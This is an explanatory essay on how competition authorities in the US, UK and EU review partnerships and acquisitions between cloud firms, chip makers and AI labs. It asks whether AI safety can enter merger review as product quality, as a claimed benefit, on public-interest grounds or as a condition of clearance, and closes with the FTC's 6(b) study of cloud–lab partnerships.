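# Safety considerations in antitrust scrutiny of AI partnerships and vertical deals

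## How competition authorities review AI deals

Antitrust law (competition law in Europe) lets public authorities examine deals between companies and stop those that would weaken competition. Since 2023, authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have applied these powers to ties between AI labs, which develop large AI models, and much bigger firms: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. These ties can also affect AI safety, the prevention of serious harm from AI systems through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. A deal may determine who controls a lab, how much computing power it has for its next model, and where its safety researchers work. Merger review developed around other concerns, mainly prices and choice, so it is unclear whether anyone in the process considers these effects.

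AI labs make these deals because they need enormous computing power to train a model and have to pay for much of it before the model earns anything. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded from its AI cases that access to money is an important input for these businesses, as it notes in its guidance on jurisdiction and procedure, *Mergers* (2025). Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can supply both the machines and the money. In return they want a large, steady customer and models they can offer to their other customers. Nvidia is in a similar position because labs buy its chips or rent them through cloud companies.

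### Types of deal

A horizontal merger joins rivals, such as two chatbot makers, and leaves customers with one fewer choice. A vertical deal joins firms at different stages of supply, such as a chip maker, a cloud provider and a lab. Authorities usually have more to prove when they challenge a vertical deal, because it doesn't immediately deprive customers of a supplier and may well cut costs. Many AI deals have both horizontal and vertical aspects, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell computing power to labs and also build their own models.

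AI deals take several legal forms. In an outright purchase, the buyer takes the whole company. In a minority stake, it takes less than half of the shares, sometimes without any votes. A cloud contract may involve no shares, only an agreement to supply computing power for payment. In a cloud–lab partnership, a cloud company both funds a lab and supplies its computing power. In an acqui-hire, the buyer hires most of a company's team and often licenses its technology, but the company continues to exist. Merger law fits the outright purchase best, and much of the argument over AI deals has been about whether it covers the other forms.

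### The stages of a review

A competition authority first decides whether the law lets it examine a deal. If the law does not, the merger review ends, however worrying the deal may be. The CMA followed this order when it reviewed Microsoft's deal with the lab Inflection, whose staff Microsoft hired in 2024. On its case page, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the CMA first invited comments on whether the hiring had created a "relevant merger situation", the UK term for a deal within its powers. It would consider harm to competition only if the hiring had done so. The CMA opened the formal inquiry on 16 July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September.

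The authority then estimates what would happen without the deal, known as the counterfactual. This estimate can decide a case. If a lab would otherwise have run out of money, its sale to a cloud company removes little competition, but if another investor was willing to fund it, the sale may remove a lot. Any such estimate involves some guesswork when the lab is young and the field is changing quickly.

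The authority then needs a theory of harm, a specific account of how the deal would leave customers worse off. In the UK the harm must amount to a "substantial lessening of competition", and US law uses a similar phrase. Firms compete on service, innovation and quality as well as price, according to the CMA's short guide for businesses, also titled *Mergers* (2025).

Finally, the authority decides whether to clear the deal, attach conditions (remedies) or block it. The CMA has 40 working days for phase 1, where a realistic prospect of harm to competition is enough to take the case further. In phase 2, an independent group of three to five people has 24 weeks, with up to eight more in special circumstances, and can intervene only if it finds harm more likely than not. A remedy may be structural (a sale of part of the business) or behavioural (a commitment about conduct). Most cases end in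 phase 1 without a remedy. The CMA may accept or impose a remedy only where it has found a competition concern, so it could not require a lab to keep up its safety testing as a condition of clearing a deal that raises no such concern.

### Foreclosure

In vertical deals, the usual theory of harm is foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of an input or a route to customers, or giving them worse terms. For example, a cloud provider that takes a stake in one lab while supplying three others could give its partner the newest chips first, charge the others more, or delay fixing their technical problems. If the provider also runs a marketplace where businesses choose among models, it could rank the rival labs' models lower. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that Gail Slater, the former head of the antitrust division at the US Department of Justice (DOJ), has raised this kind of concern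 about a dominant cloud provider.

For foreclosure to be likely, a cloud provider must be able to shut out its partner's rivals and stand to gain from doing so. Holding only a minority stake in the partner can weaken the motive. For example, a provider might earn $100 million a year in profit from a rival lab and own 30% of its partner. If it drives the rival away, it loses the $100 million and receives only 30% of any extra profit the partner makes. The partner would have to earn about $333 million more a year for the provider to break even (0.30 × 333 ≈ 100). These figures are invented, and a real provider might have other reasons to drive a rival away, such as a share of the partner's revenue. An authority still has to make a comparison like this before it can say that foreclosure is likely. It must also check whether the rival could move to another cloud.

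In December 2024, the European Commission, which reviews the larger mergers in the EU, cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai without conditions. Run:ai is an Israeli start-up whose software shares out work among chips. According to the Commission's announcement, reprinted in EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*, Nvidia probably dominated the market for data-centre graphics chips. The Commission examined whether Nvidia could make its chips work badly with software from Run:ai's competitors. It found that Nvidia had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to do so, since tools that keep the products compatible were already in wide use, and Run:ai's competitors confirmed this. Customers also had good alternatives to Run:ai.

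### Jurisdiction in the UK

UK law first requires two "enterprises" to come under common ownership or control. The deal must then meet one of the size tests, which Parliament changed from 1 January 2025.

| Test | In 2024 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Target's UK turnover above £70 million | Above £100 million |
| Share of supply | The firms together supply or buy at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, and the deal increases that share | The same, but at least one firm must have UK turnover above £10 million |
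| Hybrid | None | One firm has a share of at least 33% and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK |

The CMA has wide discretion in applying the share test. It may use any reasonable description of a good or service, even one that doesn't match a market in the economist's sense. It usually measures shares by value or volume, but in a 2020 pharmaceutical case it counted employees and, as an alternative, patents. However, the companies must overlap somewhere, so a purely vertical deal cannot meet the test. In 2024, a cloud company with no AI products could have bought a lab with UK sales of £60 million without meeting either the share test or the turnover test. The hybrid test closes much of that gap because it requires no overlap.

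"Control" is also broader here than in ordinary usage. The lowest level that counts is material influence, the ability to materially affect another firm's commercial policy. A holding of more than 25% of the votes usually confers it, because the holder can block special resolutions, and the CMA has rarely found it below 15%. But the CMA also considers board seats and whether a firm depends on an investor's money or a supplier's computing power. It identified the supply of computing power as a possible source of influence in its decisions on Microsoft's partnerships with the labs Mistral and OpenAI. Dependence counts only if it gives the stronger party real influence over strategic decisions.

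A team can also count as an enterprise if its know-how allows a business activity to continue, and the CMA applied that reasoning to the Inflection team. Without this reasoning, companies could avoid UK merger control by hiring all of a company's staff instead of buying its shares.

Companies generally do not have to notify the CMA of a UK merger. The CMA monitors the market and can open a case itself, but it normally has four months after a deal has closed and become public to send the deal to phase 2. Firms with "strategic market status", a label for the most powerful digital companies, are an exception. They must report deals worth £25 million or more and wait before completing them, according to The Global Legal Post's *Merger Control Law Guide* (2026). In October 2025, according to the law firm Ashurst, the government announced plans to consult on legislation that would make the material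 influence and share tests more predictable.

### Thresholds in the US and the EU

In the United States, the parties to a large deal must notify both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the DOJ, then wait before completing it, usually for 30 days according to Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026*. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* sets the minimum deal value for notification in 2026 at $133.9 million. Deals worth up to $535.5 million require notification only if the parties are also of a certain size, while larger deals require it regardless of the parties' size.

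A lab with low revenue can still fall under this system if it has enough assets. According to JD Supra's *Increases to U.S. Merger Notification Thresholds Announced*, a target outside manufacturing passes the size test with $26.8 million in total assets or $267.8 million in annual sales. A software start-up with $5 million in sales and $20 million in assets could therefore sell itself for $400 million without a filing, but not if it had just raised $50 million and still had the cash. The form of the deal creates a bigger gap. According to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*, the duty to file depends on the buyer holding voting securities, assets or noncorporate interests. An ordinary cloud contract transfers none of these, and hiring people does not clearly do so either. The agencies can still challenge a deal that didn't require a filing, but they may learn of it late.

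EU merger thresholds are based on turnover alone. The European Commission normally reviews a merger if the firms have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes an alternative test with lower thresholds of €2.5 billion worldwide and €100 million in the EU for each of two firms, plus further minimums in at least three member states. Because both tests require two firms to meet the EU threshold, a buyer's own sales are never enough, however large it is. Turnover measures a company's sales last year, while the price of an AI lab reflects its researchers, its models and investors' expectations. Run:ai, for example, had negligible revenue when Nvidia bought it.

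### Illumina/Grail and the call-in powers

For some years the Commission got around this problem by using Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which allows member states to ask it to examine a merger below the EU thresholds. The Commission began inviting these requests even from states that could not review the deal themselves. It did so when Illumina, a US genetics company, tried to buy Grail, a developer of cancer blood tests with no turnover anywhere. France made the request and five other countries joined.

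On 3 September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that a national authority cannot refer a deal to the European Commission if it has no power to examine that deal under its own law (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Illumina-Grail merger*, press release, 2024). The judges emphasised legal certainty, saying companies must be able to work out easily whether they need approval and from whom. The ruling took away the Commission's most flexible tool against purchases of small but promising firms, including AI start-ups.

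Some countries' laws give competition authorities call-in powers, which let them demand to see a deal below their usual thresholds. The European Competition Network's *Joint Statement on the Implementation of Merger Call-In Mechanisms* (2026) lists nine EU states that have these powers: Bulgaria, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. Iceland and Norway also have them, and twelve more countries, including France and the Netherlands, are considering them. Italy may call in a deal up to six months after it closes if the deal seems to pose concrete risks to competition and also meets certain size conditions. A&O Shearman's *Driving uncertainty* counts ten Italian call-ins since 2023. Two led to remedies, and the parties abandoned one of the deals.

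A call-in can also lead back to review by the Commission. Italy called in the Run:ai deal and, on 30 September 2024, less than four weeks after the Illumina judgment, asked the Commission to take it over. The Commission agreed and cleared the deal, but Nvidia sued anyway. According to *Nvidia v Commission* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the company argues that loosely defined, after-the-fact powers create the same uncertainty the court had just condemned in Illumina, and that Italy's request came too late. *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in* (Boyce, 2026) reports that at a March 2026 hearing, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in in the Italian courts. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, is due to rule in December 2026. If Nvidia wins on its first argument, national authorities would presumably keep their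 call-in powers but could no longer refer such cases to the Commission so easily.

Authorities can also challenge a small acquisition as an abuse of dominance, but only if the buyer is already dominant. Wolters Kluwer's *Predictably Uncertain* cites the Towercast judgment, in which the Court of Justice allowed this approach.

### From jurisdiction to harm: an invented example

If a company with 30% of UK chatbot use and UK turnover well above £10 million buys a firm with 2%, the CMA has jurisdiction because the deal raises the company's share to 32%, above the 25% threshold. It would have jurisdiction even if the smaller firm had 0.1%, because the law sets no minimum increase. If the target instead makes safety-testing software and has no chatbot, the deal doesn't increase the buyer's chatbot share, and 30% falls short of the 33% in the hybrid test. Unless the CMA can find another service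 for which the deal meets either test, it has jurisdiction only if the target's turnover exceeds £100 million.

The CMA's jurisdiction over the chatbot deal is very little evidence that the deal would harm competition. To judge that, the CMA would examine who serves the other 68% of use, how readily people switch, and whether the small firm was declining or was the one rival the buyer feared. If several strong competitors remain and the small firm was losing users, the CMA would probably clear the deal in phase 1.

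American authorities might start out more suspicious. They measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' market shares, and this deal would raise the total by 2 × 30 × 2 = 120 points. The 2023 FTC and DOJ guidelines presume harm when a merged firm has over 30% of a market and the rise exceeds 100 points. The companies can rebut that presumption, and they could also dispute that "chatbot use" is a market at all. In the EU, a small increase can matter a lot when the buyer is already dominant. *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* (Schrepel, 2026) describes a General Court judgment of September 2026 that upheld the Commission's veto of Booking's purchase of the flight agency eTraveli. The court accepted that an increase of a few tenths of a per cent could be enough. But the Commission had put Booking's share of the relevant hotel market at 60 to 70%, roughly twice that of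 the imaginary chatbot company.

Safety is not a separate step in the review procedure, although an authority might consider it within another step, for instance by treating it as part of a product's quality. A clearance therefore does not mean that anyone found a deal safe, and a deal that raises competition concerns may not affect safety. In every case, whether the reviewer weighed the effects on AI safety is a separate question from what the deal changed for safety.

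## Whether merger law can take safety into account

AI safety could enter a merger review in four ways. An authority could treat safety as part of a product's quality and object to a deal that weakens competition on safety. The merging companies could present better safety as a benefit that makes up for lost competition. A minister could intervene on a public-interest ground unrelated to competition. Or the authority could clear a deal only if the companies promise to maintain certain safety practices.

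Safety concerns do not fit naturally into merger analysis. The International Competition Network (2025), a body through which national authorities agree on good practice, says merger analysis is meant to identify mergers that may harm competition and prevent or remedy them. A safety argument therefore has to show how a merger affects competition, unless another law allows authorities to consider safety.

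### Safety as product quality

Authorities can most easily consider safety as part of product quality, because they already accept that companies compete on more than price. Suppose two labs each sell hospitals a model that summarises patient notes, and each tries to win contracts by showing that its model invents fewer drug doses. If one lab buys the other, both have less reason to reduce these errors. An authority could treat that as a loss of competition under existing law.

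Privacy offers a precedent. When the European Commission reviewed Microsoft's purchase of the professional network LinkedIn in 2016, it took the view that privacy concerns as such fell outside EU competition law, but that it could consider privacy where consumers saw it as a significant part of quality. It found that professional networks competed on privacy, and worried that the deal might push aside rivals such as Germany's Xing, which seemed to protect users' data better.

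An authority would have to ask whether customers choose between AI labs partly on safety. It could look at tenders, records of why customers switched, and internal emails about matching a rival's test results. The strongest case against a vertical deal would probably involve something labs need for safety work. If a cloud company bought the leading maker of safety-testing tools and withheld them from other labs, this would be ordinary foreclosure, because the rival models would get worse in a way their customers might notice.

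Customers care about only part of what AI safety covers. A hospital wants a model that doesn't make mistakes, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen, and some customers would even count refusals as a defect. If a lab loses control of a system, no customer bears more than a small share of the harm. Economists call harms that fall on outsiders externalities. Where these are large, competition may give labs little reason to invest in safety, and an authority that measures quality by what customers want will miss the problem. Such an authority could deal reasonably well with malfunctions that hurt users, but it could do little about misuse and next to nothing about loss of control.

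### Safety as a benefit of the deal

Merging companies might argue that their deal would make AI safer. A cloud company could say that it would guard a lab's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) better than the lab does. Two labs could say that merging would make it easier to delay a risky release because they would face one fewer rival. American courts have considered arguments similar to both.

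*United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) concerned a merger between rivals, the second- and third-largest commercial banks in the Philadelphia area. The federal bank regulator had approved it. The banks argued that the city needed a larger bank to compete with New York's for big loans and attract business to the region. The Supreme Court ruled against the merger, which would have given the new bank at least 30% of the local market. Justice Brennan wrote that no "ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits" could save a merger that may substantially lessen competition. The Court thought judges were badly placed to make such a choice and that Congress had already made it. In 1966 Congress amended the law to allow a bank merger if its benefits to the community clearly outweigh the harm to competition, but there is no equivalent exception for AI companies.

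*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an agreement among competitors, not a merger. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price for a contract. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to do cheap and careless work, leaving the public with dangerous buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. It held that judges may ask how an agreement affects competition, but not whether competition is good, and that an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The Court also assumed that a free choice among suppliers improves safety along with everything else. That is an empirical claim, and it looks weakest where the people at risk are not the people choosing, as when a bridge falls on someone who never hired the engineer. The Court considered such risks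 and decided that they did not change the result.

Under *Philadelphia National Bank*, merging companies cannot defend a merger by arguing that the public gains more than customers lose. Rivals also cannot justify an agreement to compete less by arguing that competition is dangerous, under *Professional Engineers*. That is why labs that want to coordinate on safety have sought an exemption from antitrust law. It would be odd if companies could achieve by merging what they may not achieve by agreement. If a lab defended buying a rival on the ground that the purchase would end a reckless race, it would be presenting the loss of competition as the benefit.

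Courts have been more receptive to safety arguments where customers can choose the safer product. *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023) concerned Apple's app store rules. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the rules made iPhones more secure and counted this in Apple's favour, because people who preferred a more open system could buy an Android phone. By the same reasoning, a lab can presumably offer a more restrictive and safer product, but it can't defend removing the alternatives on the ground that they were less safe.

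Merging companies can also argue that a deal will improve their product so much that competition ends up stronger. A 2015 Ninth Circuit case about St. Luke's, a non-profit hospital system in Idaho, shows how hard this argument is to win. St. Luke's had bought a large doctors' practice in the town of Nampa, and together they had nearly 80% of the market for adult primary care there. The FTC, the state and two rival hospitals sued. The trial judge believed that St. Luke's meant to improve care and that the merger would probably do so, but still ordered it to give up the practice, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order.

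The appeals judges doubted that better quality could ever justify an otherwise unlawful merger. Even if it could, St. Luke's would have had to prove that the improvement was real, that it would increase competition rather than only benefit St. Luke's, and that it could not be achieved without the merger. St. Luke's wanted its doctors to work as a team and share electronic records, but independent doctors could already get access to the records system, and the trial judge had seen no good evidence that doctors had to be St. Luke's employees to work as a team.

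A cloud company that promised to protect a lab's weights would face the same questions: whether the lab's security is worse than the buyer's, whether the buyer would improve it, and why the lab couldn't get the same protection through an ordinary cloud contract. The last would be hard to answer, since cloud companies sell security to thousands of customers they don't own. A buyer could also promise to spend more on safety research, but it could cut that budget a year later.

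British law is more generous. Once the CMA has found harm to competition, it may consider "relevant customer benefits" (lower prices, or better quality, choice or innovation) when it decides what to do about the harm. In 2017 it cleared a merger of two Manchester hospital trusts on this basis. NHS Improvement, which then oversaw English hospitals, had advised that patients would get better care, and the CMA concluded that this outweighed the harm to competition. The Manchester trusts made much the same argument as St. Luke's and won. It helped that English hospitals compete very little on price, that the statute let the CMA weigh the benefit, and that an expert body could vouch for it. The benefit must still go to customers, however, and if a merger made an AI disaster slightly less likely, most of the people it protected would not be customers of either lab.

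### Public-interest grounds in the US and the UK

US merger law gives no minister a general power to allow or block a deal in the public interest. In 2016, the US government told the OECD that the public interest "is best served by focusing exclusively on competition considerations" (quoted in O'Keefe, *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, 2020). Other bodies deal with other concerns. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, for example, screens foreign purchases for threats to national security, but it would not normally review a deal between Microsoft and an American lab.

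In the UK, ministers can take a merger decision out of the CMA's hands, but only on grounds listed in the Enterprise Act 2002:

- the media, including accurate news, free expression, a sufficient range of views and owners, and broadcasting standards;
- the stability of the financial system;
- the country's ability to deal with public health emergencies.

AI safety is not on the list of grounds, but ministers can add one with Parliament's approval, and they have done so quickly before. In 2008 the government added financial stability so that Lloyds could take over HBOS, a failing bank, despite a warning from the competition authority of the time. It added public health emergencies in 2020, a few months into the covid pandemic. A government could add AI safety in the same way, and a minister would then make the decision.

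National security was also on the list until the National Security and Investment Act 2021 created a separate system for it. Ministers used the older power in November 2021 to order an in-depth review of Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, the British chip designer, on both competition and national-security grounds. Nvidia abandoned the purchase three months later.

The 2021 Act applies to both British and foreign buyers. It requires government approval before a buyer takes more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company working in certain sensitive areas, including AI. The 2021 definition covers only AI that identifies or tracks people, objects or events, AI for advanced robotics, and AI for cyber security. A company that makes only a general chatbot might therefore fall outside it, though the government consulted on changes to the list in 2025. Ministers can also call in deals that nobody had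 to notify, including some that give the buyer only material influence and some purchases of technology without the company that made it.

The Act does not define "national security". A minister could plausibly use that ground to deal with the theft of a dangerous model or its use in cyberattacks, and could attach conditions to a deal without finding any harm to competition. It would be harder to use the same ground to address a buyer's poor record on testing.

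### The EU's Article 21(4) and the 2026 merger guidelines

The Commission alone decides whether a large merger would harm competition in the EU, but Article 21(4) of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states protect other legitimate interests. The law firm Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026) explains that a government may act without asking first if it wants to protect public security, media plurality or the financial soundness of banks and insurers. For any other interest, it must notify the Commission and wait for approval. A government can block a merger that the Commission has cleared, or attach conditions to it, but it can't allow one that the Commission has prohibited.

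New merger guidelines are the first to explain in detail how governments may use Article 21(4). The Commission published a draft on 30 April 2026 and adopted the final version on 7 December, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The guidelines apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027 and replace two sets from 2004 and 2008. Germany and France had pushed for changes, according to Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026). The changes were mainly meant to help European companies grow.

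Public security is the most likely ground for blocking an AI deal over safety. The April draft of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026) restates the courts' view that this ground requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. It also warns governments not to use public security for purely economic ends, a point that MLex (2026) had highlighted from a leaked version. A deal that would put a dangerous model within reach of a hostile state might meet this standard, but a general feeling that the buyer takes safety less seriously than the seller probably would not.

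A government could instead ask the Commission to recognise AI safety as a separate public interest. The Commission has accepted water supply and consumer protection in the past, and AI safety is arguably no less related to competition than those are. Under the draft, the government would have to identify specific risks, give evidence for them and show that no milder measure would work. The Commission would be more likely to accept conditions on a deal than a ban.

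The European Commission's draft merger guidelines define market power to include the ability to reduce quality, choice, innovation, privacy, sustainability or resilience below competitive levels, as quoted in *EC's Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (Baeten, Batchelor and colleagues, 2026). The definition does not mention AI safety, which would have to be treated as an aspect of quality or resilience. The final guidelines still recognise resilience as a competitive factor, according to EUbusiness.

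The draft defines resilience as the market's ability to keep serving customers through a serious shock. Relevant factors include diverse supply chains, secure critical infrastructure and defence readiness. Some AI risks fit this definition well. If most European hospitals and power companies relied on one lab's models, a single flaw or cyberattack could hit all of them at once, and a merger that pushed more of them towards that lab would increase that risk. But the definition concerns continuity of supply, so a lab whose models help criminals write malware would still count as resilient if its service stayed reliable.

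The draft guidelines also give companies more room to claim benefits. Houthoff describes such claims as a last resort under the old guidelines, whereas the draft encourages companies to present a "theory of benefit" from the start. The benefit must be verifiable, result from the merger itself and reach consumers. It can be a "collective benefit", which goes to a wider group than the customers in the affected market. A lower risk of AI accidents would be an obvious candidate. However, the draft requires that the customers harmed by the merger largely belong to the group that benefits, and that their gains fully make up for their losses.

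A hypothetical example shows how demanding that is. Two labs merge, and their European customers pay €200 million a year more as a result. The labs prove that the merger also cuts the yearly chance of a €50 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Society gains €500 million a year on average (0.01 × €50 billion), far more than the customers lose. But if those customers would bear only a tenth of the damage from an accident, their share of the gain is €50 million, which is less than their loss, so the benefit does not justify the merger. The example also assumes that the labs can prove the change from 2% to 1%, and there is no accepted method of doing that for a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet.

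The European Round Table for Industry, a group of chief executives of large companies, complained in its comments on the European Commission's draft that such a high threshold makes benefits outside the affected market irrelevant in practice. For safety, the threshold at least has the advantage of excluding vague promises.

The draft might also affect safety indirectly, through the labour market. According to Baeten and colleagues, the Commission could investigate whether a merger leaves specialised workers with too few alternative employers. Safety researchers at AI labs fit that description. A researcher can more easily object to a reckless release if they can move to a rival, and a merger that removes the rival makes objecting harder. The Commission would be concerned with pay, working conditions and mobility, though, and any effect on safety would be a side effect.

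### Safety as a condition of clearance

Authorities attach conditions to a merger to solve a competition problem, so they can attach a safety condition only when that problem involves safety. For example, if the CMA found that a merger between two labs that sell to hospitals would weaken competition over accuracy, it might accept a promise to keep publishing error rates measured by an outside tester.

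The Commission accepted a comparable commitment when it cleared Google's purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, in 2020. Google promised that for ten years it would not use Europeans' Fitbit health data for advertising, and a trustee monitored whether it kept the promise. The condition protected privacy, but the Commission imposed it because the data would have strengthened Google's position in online advertising.

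Most safety commitments would be harder to supervise. A trustee can easily check whether a lab has published its error rates, but not whether it has "adequate safeguards". Labs also replace their models every few months, so any specific test in a ten-year commitment would soon be out of date. The Commission also rarely has the opportunity to secure such commitments, since it has cleared 95% of mergers without conditions over the past ten years, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

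A public body that wants safety conditions for their own sake does better to use a law other than merger law. UK ministers can impose security conditions under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained safety terms from OpenAI through their powers over charities.

### What the authorities have said about AI in general

When the CMA opened its review of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) in May 2023, it named safety among the important issues that AI raises, but chose to leave it to others. It explained that government and other regulators were already looking at many of these issues, and that it would concentrate on competition and consumer protection, the questions it was best placed to address.

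The review led to a set of principles, which the CMA revised in April 2024: access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. Transparency means that customers have the right information about a model's risks and limitations. Accountability means that those who develop and deploy a model are responsible for what it produces. These two principles come close to AI safety, and a lab that hid a known danger from its customers would violate both. But the principles are guidance on keeping markets working well, and they don't add a safety test to merger review.

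In July 2024 the heads of the European Commission's competition department, the CMA, the DOJ's antitrust division and the FTC signed a joint statement on competition in AI. They listed three risks and proposed three principles, and none of the six is about AI safety. The risks were that a few companies would control essential inputs such as chips and data, that large digital companies would entrench their power, and that partnerships and investments would help them do it. The principles were fair dealing, interoperability (making products work together) and choice.

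The signatories did mention AI that deceives consumers. They also promised to look closely at any claim that interoperability requires sacrificing privacy or security. They seem to have expected companies to cite security mainly as an excuse for keeping their systems closed.

### Proposals for change

In *Overcoming Big Tech AI Merger Evasions* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Jacob Schaal and Tekla Emborg want the Commission to use a category from the EU's AI Act in merger review. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Schaal and Emborg would presume that any company with such a model is large enough for merger review, whatever its turnover. It might then need approval before selling a minority stake or signing an exclusive cloud contract. They also suggest a stronger version, which would forbid companies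 from controlling both these models and certain other technologies or platforms.

Giorgio Monti, a competition law professor, objected in a reply that systemic risk does not indicate market power, since a company with 10% of a market could have a model that poses a systemic risk and still raise no competition problem. Schaal and Emborg conceded that the two ideas are distinct, but argued that any company that can afford so much computing power is probably one to watch. Monti agreed that computing power might be a useful proxy.

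The proposal seems better suited to deciding which deals to examine than to judging them. For now, the computing power used to train a young lab's models is probably a better guide to its importance than turnover. As computing gets cheaper, more companies with little market power will cross a fixed threshold, so the Commission would have to keep raising it, which the Act allows. But unless the legal test also changed, the Commission would still judge a deal under review only by whether it harms competition, and not by the risk that put the model in the category.

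Competition authorities could also take advice from a government body that understands AI safety, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test labs' models, so they know things about the companies that a competition authority would struggle to find out. One precedent is NHS Improvement's role in the Manchester case. Another is defence mergers, where the FTC and DOJ have traditionally worked closely with the Defense Department on deals that affect military needs, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Antitrust Policy and National Security Interests*. But the Defense Department is unusually well placed to advise because it is the customer. It also generally wants to avoid depending on a single supplier, so its interests tend to align with preserving competition. An AI safety body might well conclude that fewer labs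 would be safer, and a US competition agency could do little with that advice under current law.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* project is looking for ways to weigh security in AI antitrust cases without departing from precedent. It partly responds to a worry that the usual remedies, such as breaking up a company or making it share data, could have unintended consequences when the technology matters for defence. The same worry applies to AI safety, where the obvious example would be forced sharing of model weights.

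Past antitrust cases involving national security may indicate how much weight such advice would carry. O'Keefe, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, collected twelve American cases, starting in 1916, in which national security influenced the outcome. In some of them, security and economics supported the same outcome. In 1940, for example, the DOJ challenged an agreement between the American company Bausch & Lomb and Germany's Carl Zeiss to stay out of each other's markets for military optical instruments, which was both a classic antitrust offence and a problem for war production. Where security and economics conflicted, O'Keefe found that economics had gained weight over time and that presidents played an important part in resolving the conflict.

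O'Keefe found only one case in which the government used antitrust to pursue an unrelated security goal, and even that one is not a clear example. The government began the case against the United Fruit Company, which grew bananas in Guatemala, for economic reasons. It suspended the case for foreign policy reasons, then revived it when circumstances had changed and it wanted to appear unfriendly to the company.

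Twelve cases is a small sample, and O'Keefe acknowledges that the conclusions are very uncertain and that officials may have left no record of the most sensitive interventions. Still, advocates for national security have a huge department behind them and influence with the president. If national security has lost influence to economics in antitrust cases, AI safety would probably do worse, except where its supporters can present it as national security.

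### The risk of lobbying

The main objection to all these proposals is that competition authorities lack the expertise to judge safety claims and would receive many of them. For example, a cloud company would insist that only it could keep a lab's models secure, and its rivals would answer that it was reckless. Officials trained in law and economics could not easily tell who was right, and the companies would hold most of the evidence. Annika Stöhr and Oliver Budzinski make a related criticism of the EU's draft guidelines in ProMarket's *2026 EU Draft Merger Guidelines*, arguing that mixing competition policy with industrial and security goals opens it to capture by business. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that an authority with too many goals becomes unpredictable.

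Politicians can also exploit a vague standard. The US Federal Communications Commission applies a public-interest test when broadcasting licences change hands. In July 2025 it approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns the CBS network, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias and to have no diversity programmes. Those promises had little to do with competition, and an "AI safety" test could give officials similar leverage over what chatbots say.

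Supporters of a safety test can reply that companies already make claims about security, as the 2024 joint statement clearly recognizes, and that a formal procedure would at least expose those claims to scrutiny. The questions from the St. Luke's case would rule out many weak claims. If a company can't explain why it needs a merger rather than a contract to improve security, its claim can be rejected without evaluating a model. Published advice from a safety institute would help assess the remaining claims, although the institutes depend on the labs' cooperation for much of what they know.

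Leaving the decision to ministers, as in the UK, would keep the competition authority out of politics, but the lobbying would move to the ministers. They may also decide badly under pressure. In 2008, for example, the UK government approved the merger of Lloyds and HBOS, and it soon owned 43% of the merged bank.

An authority could also count safety only against a deal. Merging companies would then gain nothing by claiming that they would be safe. Rivals would still have good reason to exaggerate the dangers, so the authority would still need expert advice. It would also have to block a merger that harmed competition but made AI safer. How serious a drawback that is depends on how often such mergers occur.

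## The FTC study of cloud and AI lab partnerships

Cloud companies and AI labs publish little about their contracts, so outsiders can rarely tell how a partnership might affect safety. The fullest public account is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff were studying competition, but they read nonpublic contracts and internal documents, and several of the terms they describe affect when a lab can release a model and who else can use it.

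### How the FTC ran the study

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency require companies to provide information without accusing them of breaking the law. The FTC announced that its commissioners voted 3–0 in January 2024 to send such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, giving each company 45 days to respond. The agency could not rely on merger filings for this information. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft, for example, had not notified the agency of its investment in OpenAI, reasoning that it did not amount to control.

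The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) lists five requests. The agency asked for the contracts and the reasons for them, and for details of each company's influence over its partner, including over product launches, prices and hiring. It also asked for studies of each deal's likely effects, senior managers' documents about exclusivity and competition, and anything the companies had given other governments on these subjects.

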